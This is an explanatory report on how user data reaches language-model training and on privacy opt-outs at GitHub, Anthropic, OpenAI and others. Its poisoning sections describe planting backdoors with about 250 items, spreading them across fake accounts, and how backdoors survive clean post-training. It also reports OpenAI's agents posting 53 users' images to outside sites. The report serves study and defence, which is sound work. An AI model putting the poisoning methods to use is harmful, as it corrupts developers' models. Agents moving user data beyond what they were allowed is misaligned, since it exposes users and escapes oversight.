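# User-contributed training data: how it can poison language models and what privacy opt-outs change

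## How user data gets into a language model's training

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and the coding assistants in programmers' editors all run on such models. The models get their abilities from training on text and code, and much of it comes from ordinary users. Their contributions include forum answers, repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, conversations with chatbots and thumbs-down ratings on bad replies.

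Users may not want their private conversations to shape a commercial product, so many companies offer an opt-out, a setting or request that excludes a person's data from future training when inclusion is the default. Training on user data also poses a risk to developers, who cannot vet every contributor. A malicious contributor can supply data designed to teach the model something its developer never intended.

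### The training stages

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge corpus from the tokens before it. For every token, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then shifts the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true, so a malicious page changes the parameters by the same mechanism as an encyclopedia article.

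Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes the full recipe for the institute's models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 6.89% from GitHub code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. The web portion started as 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, unusual lengths, repetition and languages other than English cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored these for quality, and the best-scoring documents could appear up to seven times in the final mix. A shorter training stage followed on 100 billion tokens of selected material, 5.9% of it question-and-answer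 pairs that the team generated from Reddit posts.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions well. Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning then makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated answers less likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes two ways of doing this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many developers, including the Olmo team, finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and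 code, where a program can check the result.

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 14% of the examples and 20% of the pairs draw on WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots.

### Three channels for user data

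Commercial developers disclose much less, but the EU's AI Act now requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must state whether they trained on data from users' interactions with any of their services. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) show how user data enters training.

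**Public posts and repositories.** Both companies used Common Crawl and run their own crawlers. Anthropic also names GitHub as a source. Both say their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. Someone who comments on another person's blog can't edit that site's file, and turning off training in a chatbot's settings doesn't stop crawlers from collecting the comment.

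Interaction data is what passes between a user and an AI product, including prompts, outputs, code snippets, context, edits and ratings. A coding session can therefore contain much more than the user typed, such as files the assistant opened. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it. OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, subject to settings and opt-outs. OpenAI's answers on the EU form are easy to misread. It ticked "no" on whether it used interactions with "the AI model" and "yes" on whether it used data from its other services, and ChatGPT and Codex appear under the second answer. Anthropic ticked "yes" to both.

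**Ratings and other feedback.** A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries very little information, but it determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. The click can also make the conversation itself available for training. Anthropic's summary treats feedback through the thumbs buttons as one of the ways this happens for chats and coding sessions. Ratings also come from people other than users, and Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists data from crowd workers too.

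Neither summary gives the quantity of user data, which is typical. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 summaries, mostly at C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. It found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents what fraction of any training set one person supplied.

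### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means deliberately placing data in a training set to change what the model learns. The change may be general, such as a mild preference for one car maker over another. It may also be a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present.

Suppose a prankster wants an assistant to answer in rhyme whenever a question contains the made-up word "quillow". The prankster contributes many conversations in which the word appears and the reply rhymes. After training, the assistant rhymes (the backdoor) when a question contains "quillow" (the trigger) and answers other questions in ordinary prose. The model learns to associate the word with rhyming because doing so lowers the training penalty on the planted conversations, and the rest of the training data never contains the word, so it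 has no examples that contradict the association.

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count both unusual words and broader features of the input, such as the syntax of a sentence, as possible triggers. They list normal performance on clean inputs among the measures of a successful attack. Backdoors are hard for a developer to notice when the model performs normally, because a routine evaluation that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal them. They also separate data poisoning, the only kind available to a user who just contributes data, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

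Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed per prompt. A behaviour that appears in 5% of single attempts has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32 independent attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a headline success rate of 92.7%, counting any success in 32 attempts, for a 4-billion-parameter model whose backdoor had survived clean post-training.

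Three other problems often go under the same name.

- *Malicious instructions read during use.* A web page may contain hidden text telling an assistant to ignore its user. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of a widely used list of software risks, files this separately as prompt injection. The model's parameters stay as they were, and a fresh conversation without the page is unaffected. If the developer later trains on the conversation, though, the hidden text becomes training data like any other.
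- *Planted documents in a database the model searches.* Many assistants look things up before answering. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, added 85 doctored code samples to a searchable collection of about 12,000, and each one came up among the top three results for the request it targeted. The assistants then tended to reproduce the flaws, with no change to the underlying models. Deleting the samples from the collection removes the source of the problem, which is far easier than removing something from trained parameters.
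- *Honest but bad data.* People post wrong answers and buggy code, and they paste in confidential material without thinking. OWASP's entry on poisoning includes such accidents. They can do real damage, but honest mistakes are scattered, whereas an attacker's items all push the same way.

Definitions of "poisoning" vary, so figures from different works may not be comparable. OWASP's definition, for instance, includes tampering with the data behind search systems.

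### The attacker, and an example in numbers

From here on, this report assumes an attacker who has only an ordinary account or a web page. The attacker cannot see the training set, choose which contributions the developer keeps, or change the training code. Researchers who study web poisoning make similar assumptions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) models someone who posts comments with automated tools and cannot control which pages a crawler collects. Rogue employees and thieves with access to a company's servers are a different problem that requires different defences. The attacker can still use fake accounts to look like many contributors, since opening an account takes no special access.

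Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, and each contributes ten sessions to a training set, for a total of 10 million sessions. One attacker contributes 250 poisoned items (the poison count). The poison share, the fraction of the data that is poisoned, is then 0.0025%, or one item in 40,000. An honest user's ten sessions make up 0.0001%. The attacker has contributed 25 times as much as any other user, which would stand out if it all came from one account but not if it came from 25 accounts with ten items each.

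The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about that many documents could plant a backdoor during pretraining in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It does not automatically apply to conversations in a post-training set, which differ in kind from web documents. The same number of examples would also make up a very different share of the data depending on the training set, as the published Olmo 3 quantities show.

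| Where the 250 items land | Total items | Poison share |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining documents | 3.87 billion | 0.0000065% (1 in 15 million) |
| The invented assistant's sessions | 10 million | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples | 2.1 million | 0.012% (1 in 8,400) |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 150,000 | 0.17% (1 in 600) |

### The case against alarm

Some researchers think the danger is overstated. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most experiments assume the attacker can get data into the training set, which is hard in practice. Developers keep their datasets private and clean what they collect from the web. For its Llama models, Meta filtered data for safety, cleaned the text and removed low-quality documents. According to the paper, post-training data comes from people working under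 the developer's supervision.

He and colleagues also argue that an attacker who gets data into one stage of training has no control over the next, so later training on clean data may dilute or overwrite the planted behaviour. For instance, poison in the fine-tuning examples may fade during preference tuning. They do not rule out poisoning. They want research on realistic routes and suggest some, such as editing Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it, or posing as a paid annotator.

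The argument that attackers lack access to training data looks weakest for interaction data. Secrecy stops an attacker from reading a dataset, but poisoning only requires adding to one, and the Anthropic and OpenAI summaries show that conversations from ordinary accounts can be included in training data. Interaction data may also enter training late, and poison in a preference-tuning set has fewer later stages that could remove it than poison in a web page.

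Cleaning removes many planted comments. Graf and colleagues simulated putting planted comments through the kind of filtering used for Olmo 3. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages; 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%. But the filters were not significantly better at catching planted comments than natural ones, so an attacker can make up for the losses by posting more. The simulation used saved copies of pages, and a live site's defences against automated posting would lower the 0.13% figure.

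The evidence on dilution is mixed. Graf and colleagues studied a 1.3-billion-parameter model with poison making up 0.1% of its pretraining tokens. They measured a planted brand preference 19 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned model, and clean fine-tuning reduced the gap to under 3 points. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, however, survived post-training almost intact. A backdoor has an advantage here because clean data seldom contains its trigger and so does little to weaken the association. Later sections test both of He and colleagues' arguments for each channel.

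## Checking what a training setting covers

A user who wants to keep conversations out of training usually has to find a switch in a settings menu. OpenAI labels ChatGPT's switch "Improve the model for everyone", which gives little idea of what turning it off will do. The user needs to know whether the setting is on by default, which plans and data it covers, and what happens to data the company already has. The user also needs to know how long the company keeps the data and which exceptions still allow training on it.

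The answers change often enough that the date of a help page matters. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers Codex and explains what happens to feedback from users who have opted out. The 13 March 2026 version covered neither topic.

The table's entries for GitHub Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex come from the companies' own pages. The rest come from two 2026 news guides, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* and Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, which are less authoritative. A dash means the source gives no clear answer.

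| Service (personal plans) | Default | Earlier data after switching off | How long the company keeps chats | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | On | Collection stops from then on | — | March 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | User chooses at sign-up | No use in future training runs | 5 years if on, 30 days if off | June–July 2026 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | On; Codex environments have their own switch | Only new conversations are exempt | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | August–December 2026 |
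| Gemini | On | — | 72 hours if off; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers read | 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | On for text, off for voice | Only new conversations are exempt | — | 2026 |
| Grok | On, including public posts on X | No use in future training | — | 2026 |
| Meta AI | On; sources conflict on whether US users can opt out | Muse setting also covers earlier chats | — | 2026 |

### Defaults and plans

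Training by default is now normal for consumer chatbots. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 privacy policies, FAQs and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies didn't address training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Most of the documents date from May 2025. They show what the companies disclose, which may differ from what they do.

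Until shortly before the study came out, Anthropic trained only on chats from users who had explicitly opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the new policy as a choice, which new users make at sign-up and existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. But King and colleagues class it as an opt-out, and Engadget lists Claude among the services that train on chats unless the user switches the setting off. Users who clicked through the sign-up screens quickly may want to check that setting.

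Organisations get the opposite default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of early November 2026, excludes the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT, along with data that developers send through its API. Anthropic's consumer terms don't apply to its work, government and education products or to its API. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. Paid personal plans such as ChatGPT Pro, Claude Max and Copilot Pro+ still come under the consumer rules, so an employee who does company work on one gets the consumer default.

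### What Copilot collects

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside a programmer's editor. In March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opted out. Anyone who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out.

Suppose a programmer on the Pro plan opens a private repository and asks Copilot to fix a function. The editor sends Copilot the request, the function and some of the code around the cursor. All of that is interaction data, which GitHub may train on. GitHub's list of interaction data also includes file names, the structure of the repository, how the programmer moves around in it, the comments and documentation they write, the suggestions they accept or modify, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

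The rest of the repository is stored on GitHub's servers, and GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest". It chose the phrase deliberately, because Copilot does process private code while someone is using it. The promise doesn't cover the snippets that pass through Copilot, and someone who uses the assistant every day could send it a large part of a private codebase, one snippet at a time. GitHub explains that it needs the snippets to run the service, which is true, but it doesn't need to train on them afterwards. Opting out stops the training but still lets Copilot process snippets to answer requests.

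GitHub excludes interaction data from training if it comes from Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise or a repository that an enterprise owns. Read literally, the repository exclusion protects a company's code even when a contributor works on it with a personal Copilot plan. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* adds that accounts provided by an organisation remain under that organisation's own data protection agreement.

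Individuals who own private repositories have no equivalent. The setting applies to the person using Copilot, so an owner's opt-out covers only their own sessions. If a collaborator on a personal plan leaves training on, GitHub's terms allow it to train on the snippets of the owner's code that the collaborator sends. An owner who wants to prevent this has to ask collaborators to opt out too.

GitHub may share the data with affiliated companies, including Microsoft, and says that a user's opt-out applies to them too. It promises not to give the data to outside model providers for their own training. It also says that it filters out sensitive data and removes identifying details where possible. GitHub justifies the change by saying that programmers accepted suggestions more often, in several programming languages, from models trained on Microsoft employees' sessions. The announcement includes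 no figures, and gains from a whole workforce's data wouldn't show how much one person's sessions improve a model.

### Public repositories

None of these settings keeps a public repository out of training. GitHub describes Copilot's opt-out as applying to what passes through Copilot (inputs, outputs, code snippets and associated context), and nowhere extends it to code a user has published. GitHub built its first models partly on publicly available data, and its list of exclusions includes private repositories but not public ones. Its revised terms also state explicitly that the licence users grant over their content includes improving AI models.

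Even a broader GitHub setting would not stop other companies' crawlers from collecting the same code, and those companies' own chat settings don't stop them either. Making a repository private prevents crawlers from making new copies but doesn't remove copies others have already made. Unlike the other services here, Grok has a setting that covers a user's public posts on X as well as their chats, but it doesn't stop other companies from collecting those posts.

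### Earlier chats and how long companies keep them

When a Claude user switches off training, Anthropic will use neither their previous nor their new chats in future training runs, according to its undated page *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026. Runs already in progress continue to use the data, and finished models stay as they are. Engadget's guide says that old chats remain usable on every platform after an opt-out, but Anthropic's page is the better authority on Claude.

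ChatGPT's opt-out applies to new conversations, and OpenAI makes no similar promise about older ones. Users can delete older chats instead. In its December 2026 account of consumer data, OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. The last exception is broad because OpenAI strips identifying details from user data before training on it, so deleting a chat may come too late to remove the copy set aside for training.

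Old conversations can also enter training later than a user expects. Anthropic applies its training setting to new or resumed chats, and *Is my data used for model training?* (as of June 2026) says the data the company may use includes the entire related conversation. Someone who turns training on and then adds one question to an old chat may therefore contribute the whole chat.

The choice also affects how long Anthropic stores chats. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years; otherwise, it usually keeps chats for 30 days. If its automated systems flag chats as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic keeps those chats for up to two years and their safety classifier scores for up to seven. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also stores readable session transcripts on the user's own computer for 30 days by default.

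Companies keep some data for reasons other than training. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, as part of its safety work. Google keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours even when the user has switched activity off, according to Engadget. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google can keep it for three years, even if the user deletes their chat history. King and colleagues found that all six developers appeared to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

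### The leaked ChatGPT images

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 illustrates the risk of long storage. OpenAI's AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside image-hosting sites. The sites were public, but the links were unlisted, so the images weren't openly displayed.

The incident did involve training data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the images came from users whose data was eligible for training because they had not opted out. The agents had access because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training process, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that agents in the company's research environment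 had sent some training and evaluation data, including the images, to external services.

These accounts describe agents moving stored files, not a model reproducing images it had learned. A user's data can leak from a training set whether or not any model has memorised it. By OpenAI's account of who was eligible, opting out before uploading an image would have kept it out of that collection, unless one of the exceptions below applied.

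Anonymisation gave limited protection. OpenAI removes metadata, names and contact details, but a photograph can identify someone by what it shows. Microsoft's policy, as King and colleagues read it in 2025, went further by promising to blur faces in images before training. OpenAI declined to say whether its leaked images showed real people or were AI-generated. Anonymisation also made it harder to notify the people affected. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not do so because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to their accounts. When it disclosed the leak, OpenAI had got most of the images taken down and was still working on the rest.

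### Exceptions to an opt-out

Rating an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is the easiest exception to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out does this, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Someone could spend an hour discussing a medical problem, click thumbs-down on one unhelpful reply, and make the whole conversation eligible for training.

At Anthropic, too, rating a response can allow the conversation to be used for training even if the user has opted out, and the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy but may also make a malicious rater harder to trace. Gemini also has a feedback exception, according to Scripps News. GitHub's opt-out covers ratings along with other interaction data, so a rating there does not override it. Opted-out users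 of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini therefore need to avoid rating responses in any conversation they want to keep out of training.

Codex users have two training settings to check. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, as of November 2026, says that the ordinary ChatGPT setting covers content processed through Codex, including screenshots the agent takes while operating a computer. A separate Codex setting, "Include environments", controls whether OpenAI can train on additional context from the environments in which the agent works, which can contain connected repositories. Neither the ChatGPT setting nor an opt-out through OpenAI's privacy portal changes this setting. OpenAI's help pages don't give its default, so programmers have to check it in the Codex settings.

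OpenAI lists two more cases. Voice mode has its own control for sharing data. The other case involves Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity. During sessions in one of these programmes, Daybreak, OpenAI may use content from a personal account to improve its models even when the main setting is off. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against misuse. The opt-out still applies outside those sessions.

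Anthropic also has a safety exception. If its systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use that conversation to better detect violations of its usage policy, including by training models for its Safeguards team. The page lists this separately from the user's choice to allow training, so switching the setting off doesn't prevent it. This purpose is narrower than improving Claude in general, but it might surprise a user who expected the setting to stop all training.

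For a single sensitive conversation, using a temporary mode is simpler than checking everything a training setting covers. Anthropic does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the user's training setting is on. OpenAI excludes Temporary Chats from training but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user later saves a Temporary Chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting. Anthropic also excludes from training the raw content that Claude fetches from connected services such as Google Drive, but text that a user copies from a document into the chat counts as part of the conversation.

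Few people will find these details even by reading a whole privacy policy. King and colleagues needed six OpenAI documents, four of them FAQ pages, to establish how the company handled chat data. Most of the other companies also put important facts about training in product notices and help pages outside the main policy.

### The right to object in the EU and UK

People in the EU and UK have a legal right to object to some uses of their personal data, whether or not a company offers an opt-out setting. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart require a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One such basis, "legitimate interest", doesn't require consent, but the company must weigh its interest against the person's rights. GitHub now names AI development as a legitimate interest for users in the UK and the European Economic Area, and says they can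 exercise their right to object by writing to the company. If a person objects because of their particular situation, a company must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

This right applies only to personal data. It can therefore apply to a public post that no chatbot setting covers, but not to code that reveals nothing about an identifiable person. This difference from product settings matters most at Meta, which trains on posts, photos and captions from its social networks as well as on conversations with its chatbot. Engadget reports that people in the EU and UK can object through a form in Meta's privacy centre.

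Meta's opt-out options are less clear for Americans. Engadget says US users cannot opt out, but Scripps News describes a "Help improve our AI" switch in Muse, Meta's new AI agent, and quotes Meta as saying the switch also applies to previous interactions. The two guides may be describing different products, so US users may find the switch in Muse, but it may not cover Meta's other services. No federal law guarantees Americans a full right to opt out of AI training. California gives residents a right to request deletion, but King and colleagues note that its privacy law excludes most personal information that is already public, whereas the GDPR includes it. Neither an objection nor an opt-out removes what a finished model has already learned.

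## Estimating how much your data changes a model

One honest user's sessions probably change a model's knowledge and general skill too little to notice, because millions of other people ask similar questions and write similar code. The two main exceptions are when the model memorises a particular string, such as a password that appears in many of the user's sessions, and when the user is one of very few people who supply data on a subject, such as an obscure programming library.

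Text that resembles what a model has already learned changes it very little, and unfamiliar text changes it more. The training penalty helps explain why. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the next token, produces an update proportional to 1 − *p*. When the model already gives the token a probability of 0.99, that factor is 0.01. When it gives the token only 0.05, the factor is 0.95, which is 95 times as large.

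The invented assistant from the first section has a million users who contribute ten sessions each. If 40 of them spend all their sessions on one library that nobody else uses, each of the 40 supplies 0.0001% of all the user data but 2.5% of the user data about that library. The model may also learn about the library from public documentation, but if there isn't much of it, those 40 people could largely determine how well the assistant handles the library.

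### How researchers estimate influence

The influence of a person's data is the difference between a model trained with it and a model trained without it. To put a number on this, researchers choose something to score, such as the penalty on a test question, and calculate:

influence = score after training on all the data − score after training on all the data except yours

Measuring one user's effect on a commercial model directly would mean training the model again without their data, which is far too expensive to do for one user. Even a second run might not reveal the effect, because training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data. Two models trained on identical data therefore still differ slightly, and that difference could easily be larger than one user's effect.

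*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the second problem by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the choice of data can change the result. To avoid retraining, it gives each training example a weight of 1 and calculates the rate at which the score would change if that weight changed slightly. It then assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate down to a weight of 0, which is the same as removing the example. If the rate is 0.002 for one of your sessions, removing that session should lower the score by about 0.002. The estimate for ten sessions is the sum of their ten rates.

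The method works well where researchers have checked it. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and retrained it after dropping random 1% subsets of the data. Their predictions correlated at 0.97 with the real results, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. But 1% is a lot of data. For the invented assistant, it would be 100,000 sessions from 10,000 users.

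Compute is the main obstacle to using this method on a large model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, explain that the method needs a separate pass back through the whole training run for every prediction, and each pass takes about as much compute as training. Their version uses less compute by combining several predictions in one pass. They tested it on a small image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

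Approximations take less compute but are less reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

Yu and colleagues found that repetition of a fact across many documents is one reason for the failures. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. They checked whether standard methods could find those documents. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

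The standard methods average their scores over a whole document, which obscures the few tokens that matter. Yu and colleagues changed how the methods score tokens and counted only the highest-scoring ones, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. A simple keyword search also did well throughout, because the invented names were distinctive. A developer would therefore have a decent chance of finding whose data a model learned from about an obscure library, but little chance of working out how much each contributor added to its knowledge of ordinary Python.

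### Memorised text

A user's data can have a negligible effect on a model's general skill and still leave a recognisable string in it. A model has memorised a training sequence when it has encoded the sequence well enough to give it a very high probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

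Passing this test doesn't prove memorisation, because some text is easy to predict. A capable model might complete a list of the months without having memorised any particular document that contains one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that was not in the model's training data. It counts a match as extraction only if the model gave the training text a higher probability than ordinary predictability would explain.

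*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that some estimates put memorisation at between 0.1% and 10% of a model's training sequences. These are averages for particular models and datasets, and memorisation is too uneven for a user to infer from them whether a particular string is at risk. Repetition is one of the best predictors of memorisation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that memorisation increases with the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model and the amount of context in the prompt. Someone who asks for many different completions can also recover text that doesn't appear in the model's most likely answer.

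A model also memorises the same passage less well when the rest of the training corpus is larger. *Hubble* (2025) calls this effect "dilution" and found it by training models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted test passages.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the threat of models reproducing pretraining text word for word is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times in the training data. Developers train on huge and varied corpora and usually go through them only a few times, so a model has little opportunity to memorise a rare passage.

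That is more reassuring for someone who mentioned a private matter once in a chat than for a programmer whose access key sits in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session, because 200 sessions could contain 200 copies of the key. Developers can filter out keys and remove duplicates, but users can't check how well this works. Interaction data may also go into the smaller post-training sets, where it is diluted less.

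### What companies say they gain

Companies collect data from so many people that the total could be valuable even if each person adds almost nothing. Their public evidence of that value is weak. GitHub reported that training on Microsoft employees' sessions raised acceptance rates, but it didn't say what it compared the new models with or whether the accepted code was good. A programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or accept code that contains a bug. Training on accepted suggestions could even favour code that only looks right at first glance.

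GitHub also infers from the employees' data that sessions from the general public would help with a wider range of tasks. That is plausible, since Microsoft's staff don't do every kind of programming, but results from employees can't confirm it.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, similarly says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Detailed Code-Related Data Collection* that shared data helps it improve completions, detect unsafe code and reduce false alarms. Like GitHub, it gives no figures. It says it wants detailed data because anonymous usage statistics show which features people use, while edit histories, prompts and responses show where the AI succeeded or failed on real work.

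### Why coding sessions are so informative

The data researcher Nick Vincent develops this point in *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (2026). With an ordinary chatbot, a company often can't tell whether an answer helped. Few people click the thumbs buttons, and someone who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up.

A coding session leaves much better evidence. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a note-taking app load faster. The agent reads the relevant files, edits some and runs the tests, two of which fail. It fixes the code and the tests pass, but the programmer tries the app and replies that searching is now slower. Without anyone having to rate anything, the transcript contains the task, the files, each edit, the test results and a correction from someone who used the software.

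This is close to what a developer needs for reinforcement learning on code, because the user has supplied a realistic task and often a way to check the solution. Vincent calls this work "data labor" and thinks agents increase its value, because they make tests easier to write and the tests make the transcript more useful. Some sessions will still be poor data. An agent may write bad tests that the user never looks at, and passing those tests is weak evidence that the code works.

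Vincent warns that someone who allows training could end up contributing a whole repository, or even most of the files on their computer, because agents search the user's files for whatever seems relevant. He argues that even a user who ran all the tests in secret would find it hard to hide signs of success, since continued work with the agent would reveal the code's progress.

His argument is about the kind of information sessions contain, and he doesn't measure how much training on them improves a model. Still, it suggests that counting sessions or tokens understates how much a model can learn from a coding session compared with a casual chat of the same length.

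### What happens when many people opt out

Even if one person's absence makes almost no difference, many absences together might. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* using websites that block AI crawlers. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked any of the main AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with and without the blocked sites.

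The models performed about equally well. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model that respected the opt-outs averaged 42.8, and the model that ignored them averaged 42.5. The small lead came from a single test, on which the first model scored 57.5 and the second 52.2. Without that test, the first model averaged 41.1 and the second 41.4. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers, which made up about 4% of the tokens, gave an average of 42.6.

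One explanation is that other sites republish the same material. Pages that shared a long passage with *The New York Times* made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so respecting the opt-outs removed only about a quarter of them. Similarly, a chat user who opts out can't stop a colleague from pasting the same document into another account.

The losses were clearer in specialised areas. The models trained without the blocked sites did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions designed to mislead them with altered facts. Fan and colleagues also continued training a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, this time with the blocked medical sites restored. It scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4 after the same extra training without those sites. On a set of public health and science questions,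 it scored 46.9, compared with 44.5. Scores also moved by about a point when the researchers restored unrelated sites, so the biomedical gain is only modest evidence that the medical sites helped. In a shorter run, restoring them did not improve the biomedical score.

Respecting the opt-outs also reduced memorisation a little. When Fan and colleagues prompted the models with the openings of *New York Times* articles, the model trained without blocked sites produced a longest match with the original text that was about 8% shorter. That model also did slightly worse on factual questions about the articles. Larger models would probably show bigger effects. Among the publicly available Qwen2.5 models, the average longest match was 59% longer at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion.

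All of this concerns web pages, which are often replaceable. Nobody republishes private coding sessions, so a mass opt-out from Copilot or Codex might hurt models more per token than losing web pages would. But developers can replace some of that data by paying programmers or using their own employees' sessions, as GitHub has done.

### Data strikes

People can also withhold their data to put pressure on a company. *Data Leverage* (2020), an earlier paper by Vincent and colleagues, calls this a data strike. It suggests that strikers can be more effective if they concentrate on one area, such as a single film genre in a recommendation system, or recruit the heaviest users, whose data has a disproportionate effect.

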